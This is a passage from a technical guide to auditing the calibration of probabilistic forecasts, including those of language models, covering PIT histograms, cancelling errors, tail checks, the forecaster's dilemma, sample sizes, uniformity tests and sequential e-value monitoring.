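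Different kinds of faults can also cancel out. According to the abstract of *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, unreliable forecasts can produce a flat histogram. Gneiting and colleagues simulate an example by Hamill, who wrote that paper. A master forecaster gives each question at random to one of three students. The first centres the forecast half a unit too high, the second centres it half a unit too low, and the third centres it correctly but states a standard deviation 1.3 times too large. The first two students together produce a U-shaped histogram, and the third produces a hump. The lowest tenth of the PIT scale receives 21.7% of the first student's outcomes, 3.7% of the second's and 4.8% of the third's. The average is 10.1%, close to the 10% expected in a flat histogram. The cumulative plot never departs from the diagonal by more than 0.0032.

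Wallis, in *Evaluating density forecasts*, objects that the simulation has "some unrealistic features". Gneiting and colleagues call their own forecasters "caricatures", though they add that conditional biases are common in practice. The objection doesn't affect the proof that wrong forecasts can give a flat histogram, but it does affect how worried an auditor should be. Errors must be carefully balanced to cancel exactly, but they can partly cancel with much less balance. A language model that is biased on some topics and too cautious on others could easily have a flatter histogram than its calibration warrants.

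Passing the marginal check as well as having a flat histogram still doesn't prove good calibration. In an example from Gneiting and Resin, the outcome falls in a low, middle or high band and is spread evenly within that band. The system issues three different forecasts equally often.

| Forecast | Stated chance of low, middle, high | True chance of low, middle, high | Share of PIT values in each quarter of the scale |
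|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% | 25%, 25%, 10%, 40% |
| B | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% | 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% |
| C | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 25%, 25% |

Each quarter of the scale gets 25% of the PIT values on average, so the histogram is flat. The system is also marginally calibrated, because outcomes fall in each band one third of the time, which matches the average stated probability. But someone who relied on forecast A would expect a middle outcome 25% of the time and see one only 10% of the time. An auditor can detect the problem with a threshold check at the midpoint of the middle band, where forecast A gives a 62.5% chance of a lower outcome and the true frequency is 55%. The check would miss it at the border between the middle and high bands, where A and B both state 75% and their true frequencies of 60% and 90% average to 75%.

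### Biases that look like overconfidence

Hamill warned that opposite biases can also produce a misleading U-shaped histogram. Suppose a system states the correct standard deviation on every question but centres its forecasts one standard deviation too high on half of them and one too low on the other half. Each pull is the sum of a standard normal error and a shift of +1 or −1. The shifts average to zero, but they add 1 to the variance of the pulls, so the pull width is $\sqrt{1+1}\approx 1.41$.

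The next table compares this system with one whose forecasts have the right centre but should be 1.41 times as wide.

| | Shifted up or down | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pull | 0 | 0 |
| Pull width | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| PIT values in each outer tenth | 20.0% | 18.2% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 73.6% | 75.5% |

With 300 questions, chance alone moves the coverage by about 2.5 percentage points, so an auditor couldn't use these numbers to tell the two systems apart.

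The right fix depends on whether anyone can predict the direction of the shift. If the system is too high on economic questions and too low on political ones, the auditor can correct the centre for each topic and keep the stated widths. Widening every distribution by 41% would bring the pull width to 1, but the forecasts would still be biased on both topics and the intervals would be needlessly wide. If nothing known in advance indicates the direction, the shift is another source of uncertainty, so the distributions are too narrow and widening them is the right fix.

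### One distribution for every galaxy

Astronomers have tested how well an uninformative method can do on PIT measures when estimating the redshifts of galaxies. A galaxy's redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light, and so indicates its distance. The Rubin Observatory's sky survey will include billions of galaxies, too many to measure each redshift precisely from a spectrum, so astronomers estimate a probability distribution for each redshift from the galaxy's brightness in six colour filters.

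In *Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches for The Rubin Observatory Legacy*, Schmidt, Malz and colleagues (2020) compared eleven such methods on 399,356 simulated galaxies with known redshifts. They added a control called trainZ, which deliberately ignored the brightness measurements and gave every galaxy the same distribution, the overall spread of redshifts among 44,404 training galaxies. On the measures based on PIT values, trainZ scored better than all eleven methods.

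One of these measures was the share of PIT values below 0.0001 or above 0.9999, which should be 0.0002. trainZ matched this value exactly. FlexZBoost, a machine-learning method, had a share of 0.0202, about a hundred times the expected value.

The ranking reversed when Schmidt and colleagues used a score that depends on each galaxy's own distribution. The *conditional density estimation loss* is, up to a constant that is the same for all methods, the average of

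$$\int \hat f(z)^2\,dz - 2\hat f(z_{\text{true}}),$$

where $\hat f$ is the predicted density and $z_{\text{true}}$ is the galaxy's actual redshift. The second term rewards a method for putting a high density at the right redshift, and the first penalizes it for concentrating its density anywhere. Lower values are better. FlexZBoost had the best loss, −10.60, and trainZ had the worst, −0.83.

The unfocused forecaster and trainZ both have flat histograms, but only trainZ is calibrated. The unfocused forecaster's histogram is flat because its errors cancel. trainZ gives every galaxy the same distribution, and the test galaxies' redshifts follow that distribution because they came from the same population as the training galaxies. Apart from sampling error, trainZ is even auto-calibrated, so like the climatological forecaster it meets every standard in the hierarchy and lacks only sharpness.

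A PIT measure is therefore a poor way to choose between systems, and an even worse target for training. ANNz2, another method in the comparison, did well on the PIT measures partly because its training gave extra weight to galaxies whose PIT values matched the desired pattern. Schmidt and colleagues doubt that this weighting would help as much under more realistic conditions. They also note that real surveys use methods very similar to trainZ when they need only the overall distribution of redshifts, a task that suits trainZ well.

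### Checking subsets of the questions

Errors that cancel over a whole question set often don't cancel within parts of it, so the simplest remedy is to draw a separate histogram for each part. Useful splits are by topic, by horizon (the time between the forecast and the outcome) and by stated width. For example, dividing the simulated galaxies by brightness would expose trainZ's errors. Fainter galaxies tend to be farther away, so their PIT values would pile up near 1 and those of bright galaxies near 0.

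Splitting the questions by stated width tests whether a system can tell easy questions from hard ones. Suppose the pull width is 1.3 on the half of the questions with the narrowest distributions and 0.55 on the other half, with a mean pull of zero in both. The overall pull width is then $\sqrt{(1.3^2+0.55^2)/2}\approx 1.0$. The system looks perfect on average, but it exaggerates the difference between easy and hard questions because its narrow distributions are too narrow and its wide ones are too wide. If the questions use different units, the auditor should compare relative widths, such as the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

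A failed split by width always shows miscalibration, because the width is part of the forecast and an auto-calibrated system has uniform PIT values at every width. A failed split by topic can instead mean that the system didn't use available information. For this reason, trainZ would fail a split by brightness even though it is auto-calibrated. Most users would consider this a fault too, but fixing it takes a better-informed forecast, not just an adjustment based on the stated distributions. Resin and colleagues leave such splits out of their hierarchy, in keeping with Dawid's principle of judging forecasters only by their forecasts and outcomes. Fairness researchers call the stronger requirement of passing these splits as well *multicalibration*.

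The mix of questions also affects the overall result. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, define calibration relative to a chosen distribution of inputs, so a system may be calibrated for one mix and not for another. If its biases on economic and political questions cancel in a benchmark with equal numbers of each, a user who asks only about economics will get biased forecasts. The auditor should choose which subgroups to check before looking at the results, because if there are many, some will look bad by chance.

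Splitting becomes impractical when several characteristics matter at once. Five topics, three horizons and three widths make 45 groups, and 300 questions would leave fewer than seven in each. *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map* presents a method called Cal-PIT that uses regression instead of separate groups. It takes the PIT values from a set of past forecasts and learns how their distribution depends on the input features $x$. In effect, it estimates

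$$r(p,x)=P(\text{PIT}\le p \mid x),$$

which should equal $p$ for every $x$. If $r(0.1,x)$ is 0.25 for long-range questions about elections, outcomes on such questions fall in the lowest tenth of the predicted range 25% of the time, so the forecasts there put too little probability on low values. The same function can then correct the forecasts. The method's applications include galaxy redshifts and short-range weather forecasts from satellite images.

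For an audit of a language model, the features could be the topic, the horizon and the stated width. The regression still relies on similar questions having similar faults, because each question supplies only one PIT value. With a few hundred questions, it can detect broad trends but not a fault confined to a small subset of them.

### Calibration in the tail

Extreme outcomes often matter most to users, but they contribute little to an ordinary histogram. If 5% of outcomes exceed some critical level, a set of 300 questions will contain only about 15 of them. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, use a separate definition for this region. For a threshold $t$, a system is tail calibrated if it meets two conditions. Outcomes must exceed $t$ as often as the forecasts predict on average, and among the outcomes that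 do exceed it, the conditional PIT values

$$\frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}$$

must be uniform. The formula rescales the part of the forecast above the threshold so that it forms a complete distribution.

In the car example, suppose the threshold is 11,000 registrations, which the forecast gives a 15.9% chance of exceeding. The outcome of 11,900 has an ordinary PIT value of 0.971 and a conditional PIT value of (0.971 − 0.841)/0.159, or about 0.82. The outcome was high even for a month above 11,000, but not remarkably so.

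The frequency condition tests whether the system predicts extreme events often enough, and the PIT condition tests whether it predicts their severity. A system could predict the frequency of market crashes correctly but consistently underestimate their depth. Ordinary probabilistic calibration doesn't guarantee either condition. For example, the unfocused forecaster has uniform PIT values but overstates the frequency of outcomes above 3 by about 70%.

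Wessel and colleagues tested three kinds of model for forecasting UK wind speeds: simple statistical formulas, neural networks that output the parameters of a distribution, and more flexible generative models. None was tail calibrated, not even the most flexible. Penalizing tail miscalibration during training could improve forecasts of extreme winds, but it made overall calibration worse.

### Why the outcome must not define the subset

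*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that checking forecasts of extreme events by scoring only the questions with the largest outcomes discredits even a perfect forecaster. In the paper's simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and random noise with variance 2/3. Over all questions, the outcomes have mean 0 and variance 1. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and states the correct distribution around it. An "extremist" forecaster also knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 to it. A third forecaster ignores it and always gives the distribution of all outcomes.

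The table shows their average continuous ranked probability scores (lower is better). The score in the last column gives extra weight to high values.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes | All outcomes, weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Overall distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist does better than the perfect forecaster on the largest outcomes. For example, on questions where the outcome was 2, the predictable part and the noise were usually both high. Since the noise accounts for two thirds of the variance, it contributes two thirds of the outcome on average, or 1.33. The perfect forecaster's predictions for these questions therefore average only 0.67, while the extremist's average 3.17, which is slightly closer to 2.

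A calibration check on the largest 5% of outcomes would be just as misleading. More than 99% of these outcomes lie above the perfect forecaster's median, and its 90% intervals contain only about half of them. An auditor would conclude that the forecasts were far too low and far too narrow, even though they were the best anyone could have made. The auditor selected questions on which the noise was large and positive, and no forecaster could have identified those questions in advance.

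Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*, because a forecaster whose record will be examined only after a disaster does best by always predicting one. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, much public attention went to economists who had predicted it. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. In the simulation, when the noise was small enough, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the largest outcomes.

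Selecting questions by the forecast doesn't cause this problem. If an auditor takes all the questions on which the perfect forecaster predicted about 1.5, the outcomes will average about 1.5, because the noise is as likely to be negative as positive. The extremist's forecasts will be 2.5 too high on average in any such group. To study extreme events, an auditor can therefore look at the questions on which the system said an extreme event was likely. This shows whether its warnings are reliable, though it leaves out the extreme events that came without a warning.

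The tail check of Wessel and colleagues selects cases by outcome, but it avoids the dilemma because it cuts off the forecast at the same threshold as the outcomes. If the forecast is correct, outcomes above the threshold follow the part of the forecast distribution above it, so a perfect forecaster passes. The separate condition on frequency catches a forecaster who predicts extremes too often.

A weighted score can also emphasize extremes without dropping any questions. The *threshold-weighted* version of the continuous ranked probability score is

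$$\int w(z)\,(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\})^2\,dz,$$

where $w(z)$ can be 1 above a chosen threshold and 0 below it. On a question with an ordinary outcome, a forecaster who put a lot of probability above the threshold still pays a penalty. This version stays proper, unlike a score multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome, which rewards forecasters for shifting probability towards the favoured region. With the threshold at 1.64, which only the largest 5% of outcomes exceed, the perfect forecaster comes first again and the extremist's penalty is about 30 times as large.

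## How many questions are needed to detect a fault

Suppose a calibrated system answers 100 questions and an auditor sorts the PIT values into ten bins. The count in each bin has a mean of 100 × 0.1 = 10 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. About half of all such histograms contain at least one bin with 4 or fewer values, or with 16 or more, so an auditor could easily mistake chance variation for a fault.

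A statistical test limits such false alarms. Its *level*, usually 5%, is the highest rate at which it rejects calibrated systems. Its *power* is the probability that it detects a fault of a given size. Power rises with the number of questions, so the auditor can calculate in advance how many are needed. The calculations here assume independent questions, and correlated questions would provide less information.

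### Sample sizes for coverage and pull width

Let $p_0$ be the stated coverage and $p_1$ the true, lower coverage. With $n$ questions, a calibrated system's observed coverage has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the observed coverage is more than 1.96 of these standard deviations from $p_0$. For 80% power, the true coverage has to lie 0.84 of its own standard deviations below that limit, because a normal variable stays below its mean plus 0.84 standard deviations 80% of the time. The gap between $p_0$ and $p_1$ must therefore equal the sum of the two distances, which gives

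$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2.$$

For 90% intervals that really cover 80%, this is $((0.588+0.337)/0.1)^2$, or about 85 questions.

| True coverage of 90% intervals | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 40 |
| 80% | 85 |
| 85% | 315 |
| 88% | 1,855 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. A very small audit would detect a shortfall as large as GPT-5.4's on *QuantSightBench*, where its coverage was 75.3%, but most audits would miss a shortfall of two points. The formula relies on a normal approximation, but hits come in whole numbers, so an exact test usually needs somewhat more questions. An auditor who cares only about overconfidence can use a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and reduces the number of questions from 315 to about 250.

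The calculation for the pull width is similar. If the pulls are independent and normal, the logarithm of the observed width has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{2n}$. To distinguish a true width of $k$ from 1, the auditor needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{2(\ln k)^2}.$$

This comes to about 430 questions for a width of 1.1, about 120 for 1.2 and only 24 for 1.5.

A coverage check needs more questions to find the same fault, because it uses only whether each outcome fell inside its interval. When the pull width is 1.1, 90% intervals cover 86.5% of outcomes, and detecting this shortfall takes about 630 questions. The 50% intervals cover 46.0%, and detecting that shortfall takes about 1,240.

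The pull width loses this advantage when the pulls have heavy tails. The required number of questions is proportional to the *kurtosis* minus 1. The kurtosis is the average fourth power of the pulls after rescaling them to mean 0 and width 1, and it is 3 for a normal distribution. If it were 9, as for a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, detecting a width of 1.1 would take about 1,730 questions instead of 430, and the coverage check would be the better choice.

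### General tests of uniformity

Coverage and pull width each measure one feature of the forecasts. Other tests check for any departure of the PIT values from a uniform distribution.

The *chi-square test* squares the difference between each histogram bar's count and its expected count, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. With ten bins, it rejects at the 5% level when the total exceeds 16.9. This cut-off is approximate and becomes inaccurate when the bins hold few outcomes. Wallis (2001) therefore considers the exact small-sample distributions of such tests, and applies the tests to inflation forecasts from the Bank of England and a survey of American forecasters.

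The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* uses the cumulative plot and measures its largest vertical distance from the diagonal. At level $\alpha$, the cut-off is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, gives the 5% cut-offs as 0.136 for 100 questions and 0.071 for 365.

The *Cramér–von Mises test* adds up squared distances along the whole curve. If $u_{(1)},\dots,u_{(n)}$ are the PIT values in ascending order, its statistic is

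$$W^2 = \frac{1}{12n} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u_{(i)}-\frac{2i-1}{2n}\right)^2.$$

The *Anderson–Darling test* also adds up squared distances, but divides each by $u(1-u)$. This quantity is small near 0 and 1, where a calibrated system's curve varies least, so departures in the tails count for more.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is much better at finding shifts than wrong widths. If forecasts are centred half a standard deviation too low, the cumulative plot falls as much as 19.7 percentage points below the diagonal. If the pull width is 1.1, the plot departs from the diagonal by at most 2.3 points on each side of the middle. The test needs about 3,500 questions for its cut-off to fall to 2.3 points.

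Valentin makes the test better at detecting wrong widths by applying it to the folded values $|2u-1|$, whose cumulative plot is the coverage curve. Folding adds the two departures together, for a total of 4.6 points, and the cut-off falls to that level at about 870 questions. However, the half-standard-deviation shift now moves the curve by only 5.8 points, less than a third as much as before.

Published comparisons mostly favour the Anderson–Darling test. *An evaluation of tests of distributional forecasts* (2003) compared five tests on forecasts with errors in the mean, variance, skewness or kurtosis. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had the lowest power of the five, and Anderson–Darling was always more powerful.

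*Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics* (2026) simulates PIT histograms of different shapes and finds more mixed results. Anderson–Darling did better than the other two tests on U shapes, where Cramér–von Mises had little power, and on histograms with a sharp peak at the right edge. On humps, which indicate underconfidence, Kolmogorov–Smirnov was about twice as powerful as Anderson–Darling, and Cramér–von Mises had no power. Anderson–Darling therefore seems a sensible default for an auditor worried about overconfidence, but passing it is only weak evidence that the distributions aren't too wide.

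### Why a test for one fault finds it sooner

A general test has to allow for chance patterns of every kind, so it requires stronger evidence for each. In a chi-square test at the 5% level with 80% power, a fault has to raise the expected value of the test statistic by about 7.8 if the test measures one feature, and by about 15.7 if it measures the nine independent differences among ten bins. The ten-bin test would therefore need about twice as many questions as the one-feature test, even if its histogram captured the fault perfectly.

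Binning also loses information. To detect a pull width of 1.5, the ten-bin chi-square test needs about 65 questions, compared with 24 when testing the pull width directly. For a width of 1.1, it needs about 1,200 instead of 430.

Berkowitz's *likelihood-ratio test*, introduced in 2001, aims at two faults at once. It takes the converted PIT values $z=\Phi^{-1}(u)$ and compares how well a standard normal distribution fits them with the fit of the best normal distribution. If the converted values have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ (dividing by $n$), the statistic simplifies to

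$$\text{LR} = n\,(m^2+s^2-1-\ln s^2).$$

The test rejects calibration at the 5% level when its statistic exceeds 5.99. For 300 questions with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.1, the statistic is 8.8. A calibrated system would reach that about 1.2% of the time. Berkowitz also proposed a version that checks whether successive values are correlated.

The test can detect large faults in very small samples. In *Evaluating credit risk models using loss density forecasts*, Frerichs and Löffler simulated banks that had only ten years of annual loan losses. The asset values of any two borrowers had a correlation of 5%, but the bank's model assumed 20%. At the 10% significance level, the test could reject the model with a probability above 90%. Ten observations are enough here because the fault is so large. In a very large loan portfolio, it would give the converted values a standard deviation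 of about 0.46 instead of 1. Ten observations would be nearly useless for detecting a standard deviation of 1.1.

Berkowitz's test can also miss a large fault that doesn't change the mean and standard deviation. In the earlier example, where the forecasts were normal and the pulls were half +1 and half −1, its statistic is zero. With 100 such questions, the ten-bin chi-square statistic would be 400.

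Knüppel (2011), in *Evaluating the calibration of multi-step-ahead density forecasts using raw moments*, points out the opposite gap in tests that economists borrowed from the study of normality. Those tests use only skewness and kurtosis, so they ignore the mean and variance. If a normal forecast has the wrong variance, the converted values $z$ are still normal, with a kurtosis of 3. Knüppel instead tests whether the averages of $z$, $z^2$, $z^3$ and $z^4$ match their known values of 0, 1, 0 and 3. The wrong variance changes the averages of both $z^2$ and $z^4$, so this test can detect it.

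The choice of target can reverse the verdict. Valentin checked a year of daily temperature forecasts from a simple statistical model. The ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected them because they were biased (p = 0.001, meaning that a calibrated system would do this badly one time in a thousand). A one-sided test on the folded values, with a tolerance of two percentage points, passed them because the intervals were wide enough. Valentin considers this the right result for a safety engineer. The folded test misses small biases but can detect larger ones, since a bias of half a standard deviation cuts the coverage of 90% intervals to 85.8%. Valentin's description of the test as "effectively blind to bias" is therefore too strong.

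An auditor who suspects overconfidence before seeing the results should therefore test for it directly, and use a general test or a histogram to look for unexpected faults.

### Bands for the cumulative plot

The auditor can test calibration visually by drawing limits around the diagonal of the cumulative plot. For a calibrated system, the number of PIT values at or below any one point $u$ follows a binomial distribution with $n$ trials and probability $u$. The auditor can therefore easily calculate limits that the system's curve will fall within 95% of the time at that point.

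These *pointwise* limits are misleading because the auditor looks at the whole curve. Any of its many points can fall outside the limits, so a calibrated system's curve will do so somewhere far more than 5% of the time. A *simultaneous* band is wide enough that a calibrated system's entire curve stays inside it 95% of the time.

Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, describe how to construct such a band:

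1. Simulate many sets of $n$ uniform PIT values.
2. In each set, find the point where the curve is most surprising, and record the two-sided binomial probability there.
3. Find the value $\gamma$ that only 5% of these recorded probabilities fall below.
4. Draw pointwise limits that each have a probability of $\gamma$, instead of 5%, of excluding a calibrated system's curve.

They also give a faster method that calculates $\gamma$ without simulation. It uses the fact that the number of values below the next point on the curve depends only on the number below the current one. For 250 values, it took 0.6 seconds on a 2015 laptop, compared with 10 seconds for 10,000 simulations. In their experience, the resulting bands have a false-alarm rate within one percentage point of the target for sets of 50 to 2,000 values.

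The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also gives a simultaneous band, but its width is the same everywhere, which makes it insensitive near the ends. With 250 questions, it would allow up to 23 outcomes in the lowest 1% of the PIT scale, where a calibrated system would average 2.5 and almost never have as many as 10. The binomial band narrows towards the ends, so it can detect missing tails.

To measure power, Säilynoja and colleagues simulated sets of 100 PIT values with three families of faults. They compared their band with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and with the test that earlier research had recommended for each family. The band performed about as well as the recommended tests, except when values clustered moderately around the middle, so it is somewhat weaker at detecting underconfidence. The calculation also requires independent PIT values, and Tesso and Vehtari (2026) show in *LOO-PIT predictive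 model checking* that dependence can make the band too wide.

### Many tests on one question set

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of checks, and pointwise limits don't account for this. If an auditor checks coverage at ten levels, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40% if the checks were independent. Valentin notes that the chance is somewhat lower in practice, because all ten checks use the same questions, but still far above 5%.

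The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, as Collins and Pumplin recommend for subsets. It keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% however the tests are related. Holm's version is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

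Both corrections are stricter than necessary for coverage at neighbouring levels, because the checks largely repeat one another. An outcome inside the 80% interval, for example, is also inside the 85% interval. A joint test of the whole curve accounts for this overlap. Valentin reports that the folded Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was clearly better than ordinary coverage checks with a Bonferroni correction at detecting a pull width of 1.1 from 100 questions. But neither can do so reliably, because even a direct test of the pull width would have only about 27% power.

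Subgroups contain separate questions, so the Bonferroni correction is barely stricter than necessary, but each group is small. An audit of 300 questions has nearly 80% power to detect that 90% intervals cover only 85% of the answers. If the auditor splits the set into five topics of 60 and tests each at the 1% level, a topic's true coverage has to be as low as about 75% for its test to have the same power.

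Testing groups separately can still be worthwhile. Frerichs and Löffler describe a model that gives every borrower a 2% chance of default, when the true chance is 1% in one sector and 3% in another. If the sectors are equally large, the errors cancel and the total number of defaults looks right. But a bank that relies on the model has a reason to lend more in the riskier sector, where interest rates are higher and the model understates the danger. If it does, the errors no longer cancel. An auditor who suspects a specific fault like this can test two groups instead of twenty.

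Comparisons of several models need a correction too. If eleven models were all calibrated and their results were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one would fail a 5% test. Models that answer the same questions give correlated results, but the Bonferroni correction remains valid.

The problem can arise even with one model and one question set. Aptech's *pitTest*, a function in a commercial statistics package, runs the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, chi-square and Berkowitz tests together. According to its documentation, a well-calibrated forecast "should have non-significant p-values for all three tests". At the 5% level, up to 15% of perfectly calibrated forecasters would fail at least one test, and many miscalibrated ones would pass all three if the question set were small.

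### "Not rejected" does not mean "calibrated"

With 100 questions, an exact two-sided 5% test rejects a system's 90% intervals if 83 or fewer outcomes fall inside them, or 96 or more. A system whose intervals have a true coverage of 85% will still pass about two times out of three. Reporting a confidence interval shows this weakness. If exactly 90 of 100 outcomes fall inside, the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from about 83% to 94%.

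To show that a system is close to calibrated, the auditor has to reverse the usual assumption, presuming that the fault is larger than some tolerance and looking for evidence against that. This is called *equivalence testing*. In the standard procedure, the auditor chooses a tolerated range in advance, for example a true coverage between 85% and 95%, and runs two one-sided tests. One has to reject coverage of 85% or less, and the other has to reject coverage of 95% or more. This is roughly the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely within the range.

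If the true coverage is exactly $p$, and the tolerance is $\Delta$ on either side, 80% power requires about

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

questions. For 90% intervals, that is a little over 300 with a tolerance of five percentage points, and more than 1,900 with a tolerance of two.

Valentin also proposes a tolerance, but the test accepts a system unless its observed coverage falls short of its stated level by more than the tolerance plus an allowance for chance. Valentin describes this as a form of equivalence testing, but passing means only that the auditor failed to find strong evidence of a fault. With 100 questions and a tolerance of two points, the total allowance is 14.2 points, so 90% intervals that contained only 76 of the 100 outcomes would pass. A true equivalence test is harder to pass with a small sample.

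Valentin's tolerance does solve the reverse problem, which is that a huge question set leads to rejection for trivial faults. If the stated standard deviations are too small by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the test statistic for the pull width grows as

$$Z \approx \varepsilon\sqrt{2n}.$$

An error of 1% in the width typically becomes statistically significant at about 19,000 questions, and an error of 0.1% at about 1.9 million. Few users would care about either. With sets this large, the p-value mostly reflects the number of questions, so an auditor should report the estimated fault and its confidence interval.

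### Testing while questions are still resolving

Forecasting questions often resolve over months, and an auditor will want to look at the results before they are all in. The tests described so far require the number of questions to be fixed in advance. If the auditor runs a 5% test on all the results so far after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first rejection, a calibrated system will fail about 19% of the time.

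An *e-value* allows the auditor to check the results at any time. It is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the system is calibrated. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the system. The auditor starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each new question, so the current wealth is the product of all the e-values so far. If the system is calibrated, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$ (*Ville's inequality*). So the auditor can reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

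For 90% intervals, suppose the auditor bets that the true coverage is 80%. Each hit multiplies the wealth by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and each miss multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. For a calibrated system, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 2 = 1. If the true coverage really is 80%, the wealth reaches 20 within about 55 questions half of the time and within roughly 105 questions 80% of the time. A one-sided test with a fixed sample size needs about 70 questions for the same 80% power. Continuous monitoring therefore often detects the fault sooner, but it can also take longer, and a badly chosen bet would add to the wait.

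Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, avoid guessing the fault in advance by fitting a density curve to the PIT values seen so far. The curve's height at the next PIT value is the next e-value. Any density has an average height of 1 over a uniform distribution, so the requirement holds automatically. If past PIT values formed a U, the fitted curve is high at both ends, and another value near either end adds evidence of a fault. One version uses beta distributions, which can form slopes, humps and Us, and another uses a flexible smoothed histogram.

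In simulations with 360 questions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had higher power against biased forecasts, while both kinds of e-value had higher power against wrong widths. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects wrong widths poorly, so outperforming it there is not very impressive. The e-values were competitive only when the auditor could stop as soon as the wealth reached 20. When Arnold and colleagues looked only at the final value, the e-values rejected less often than the conventional tests.

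*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) compares the power of e-values and conventional designs in clinical trials. With 20 equally spaced looks at the data, a conventional design adjusted for those looks had a power of 86.1%, compared with 72.3% for e-values. Under continuous monitoring, the conventional design's power fell to 10%, compared with 75% for e-values. An auditor who plans to check results only a few times is therefore better off with a conventional design, while e-values are more useful when the schedule isn't fixed in advance.

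Monitoring can also uncover faults that cancel over time. Arnold and colleagues tested one-day-ahead wind forecasts for the German town of Schwerin over about five years. The overall PIT histogram looked nearly flat, and the final wealth was close to zero. But at the end of 2011 the wealth had exceeded 10 million, which has a probability of at most one in 10 million if the forecasts are calibrated. The forecasts were biased in one direction until then and in the other afterwards, so bets based on the earlier bias started to lose. Falling wealth therefore doesn't show that a system has become calibrated.

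Some monitors detect only such changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents PITMonitor, which raises an alarm when the distribution of PIT values shifts. A system that has always been overconfident to the same degree will trigger it only by false alarm. PITMonitor suits a company that has already audited a model and wants to know whether the audit still applies, but it can't replace the audit.

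The auditor can also use what is known about each question to choose bets, for example betting on high outcomes in economics and low ones in politics. *Bet on Features* (2026) develops this approach for quantile forecasts and shows that ignoring such features reduces the test's power. As with the earlier splits by topic, a rejection may then reflect information the forecasts didn't use rather than miscalibration.

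Long-range questions make monitoring harder. A system that forecasts six months ahead every month issues five more forecasts before the first outcome is known, so multiplying all the e-values together is no longer valid. Arnold and colleagues split the questions into six interleaved series, multiply within each and average the results. To keep the alarm valid at any time, they also divide by $e\ln h$, where $h$ is the number of steps ahead and $e \approx 2.72$. With $h=6$, this raises the wealth needed for an alarm from 20 to about 97, and each series contains only a sixth of the questions. Another correction reduces the wealth to allow for the worst possible results on the unresolved questions. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) warns that this "severely dampens the process" and reduces power.

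Updated forecasts of the same event need a different test, since twelve monthly forecasts of one election share only one outcome. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, test the revisions. If the forecasts are calibrated and each takes the earlier ones into account, the next forecast should equal the current one on average. A system that regularly follows one increase in its probability with another is reacting too slowly to news, and the auditor can detect this by pooling the revisions from many questions.

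## When questions or samples are not independent

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that every question provides independent evidence, which is rarely true of real question sets. A test that relies on this assumption will reject calibrated systems too often if outcomes tend to deviate from a system's estimates in the same direction, and will miss too many miscalibrated systems if the deviations tend to offset one another.

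### One event behind many questions

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, illustrate the first problem with coins. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, every coin in a later series has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, a one-third chance. A forecaster who can't see the first coin should give each later coin a 50% chance of heads. This forecast is calibrated over many repetitions of the whole game. But a single series of 100 coins will contain about 67 or about 33 heads. A test that assumes independence rejects the 50% forecast when there are 39 or fewer heads, or 61 or more, which happens about 90% of the time.

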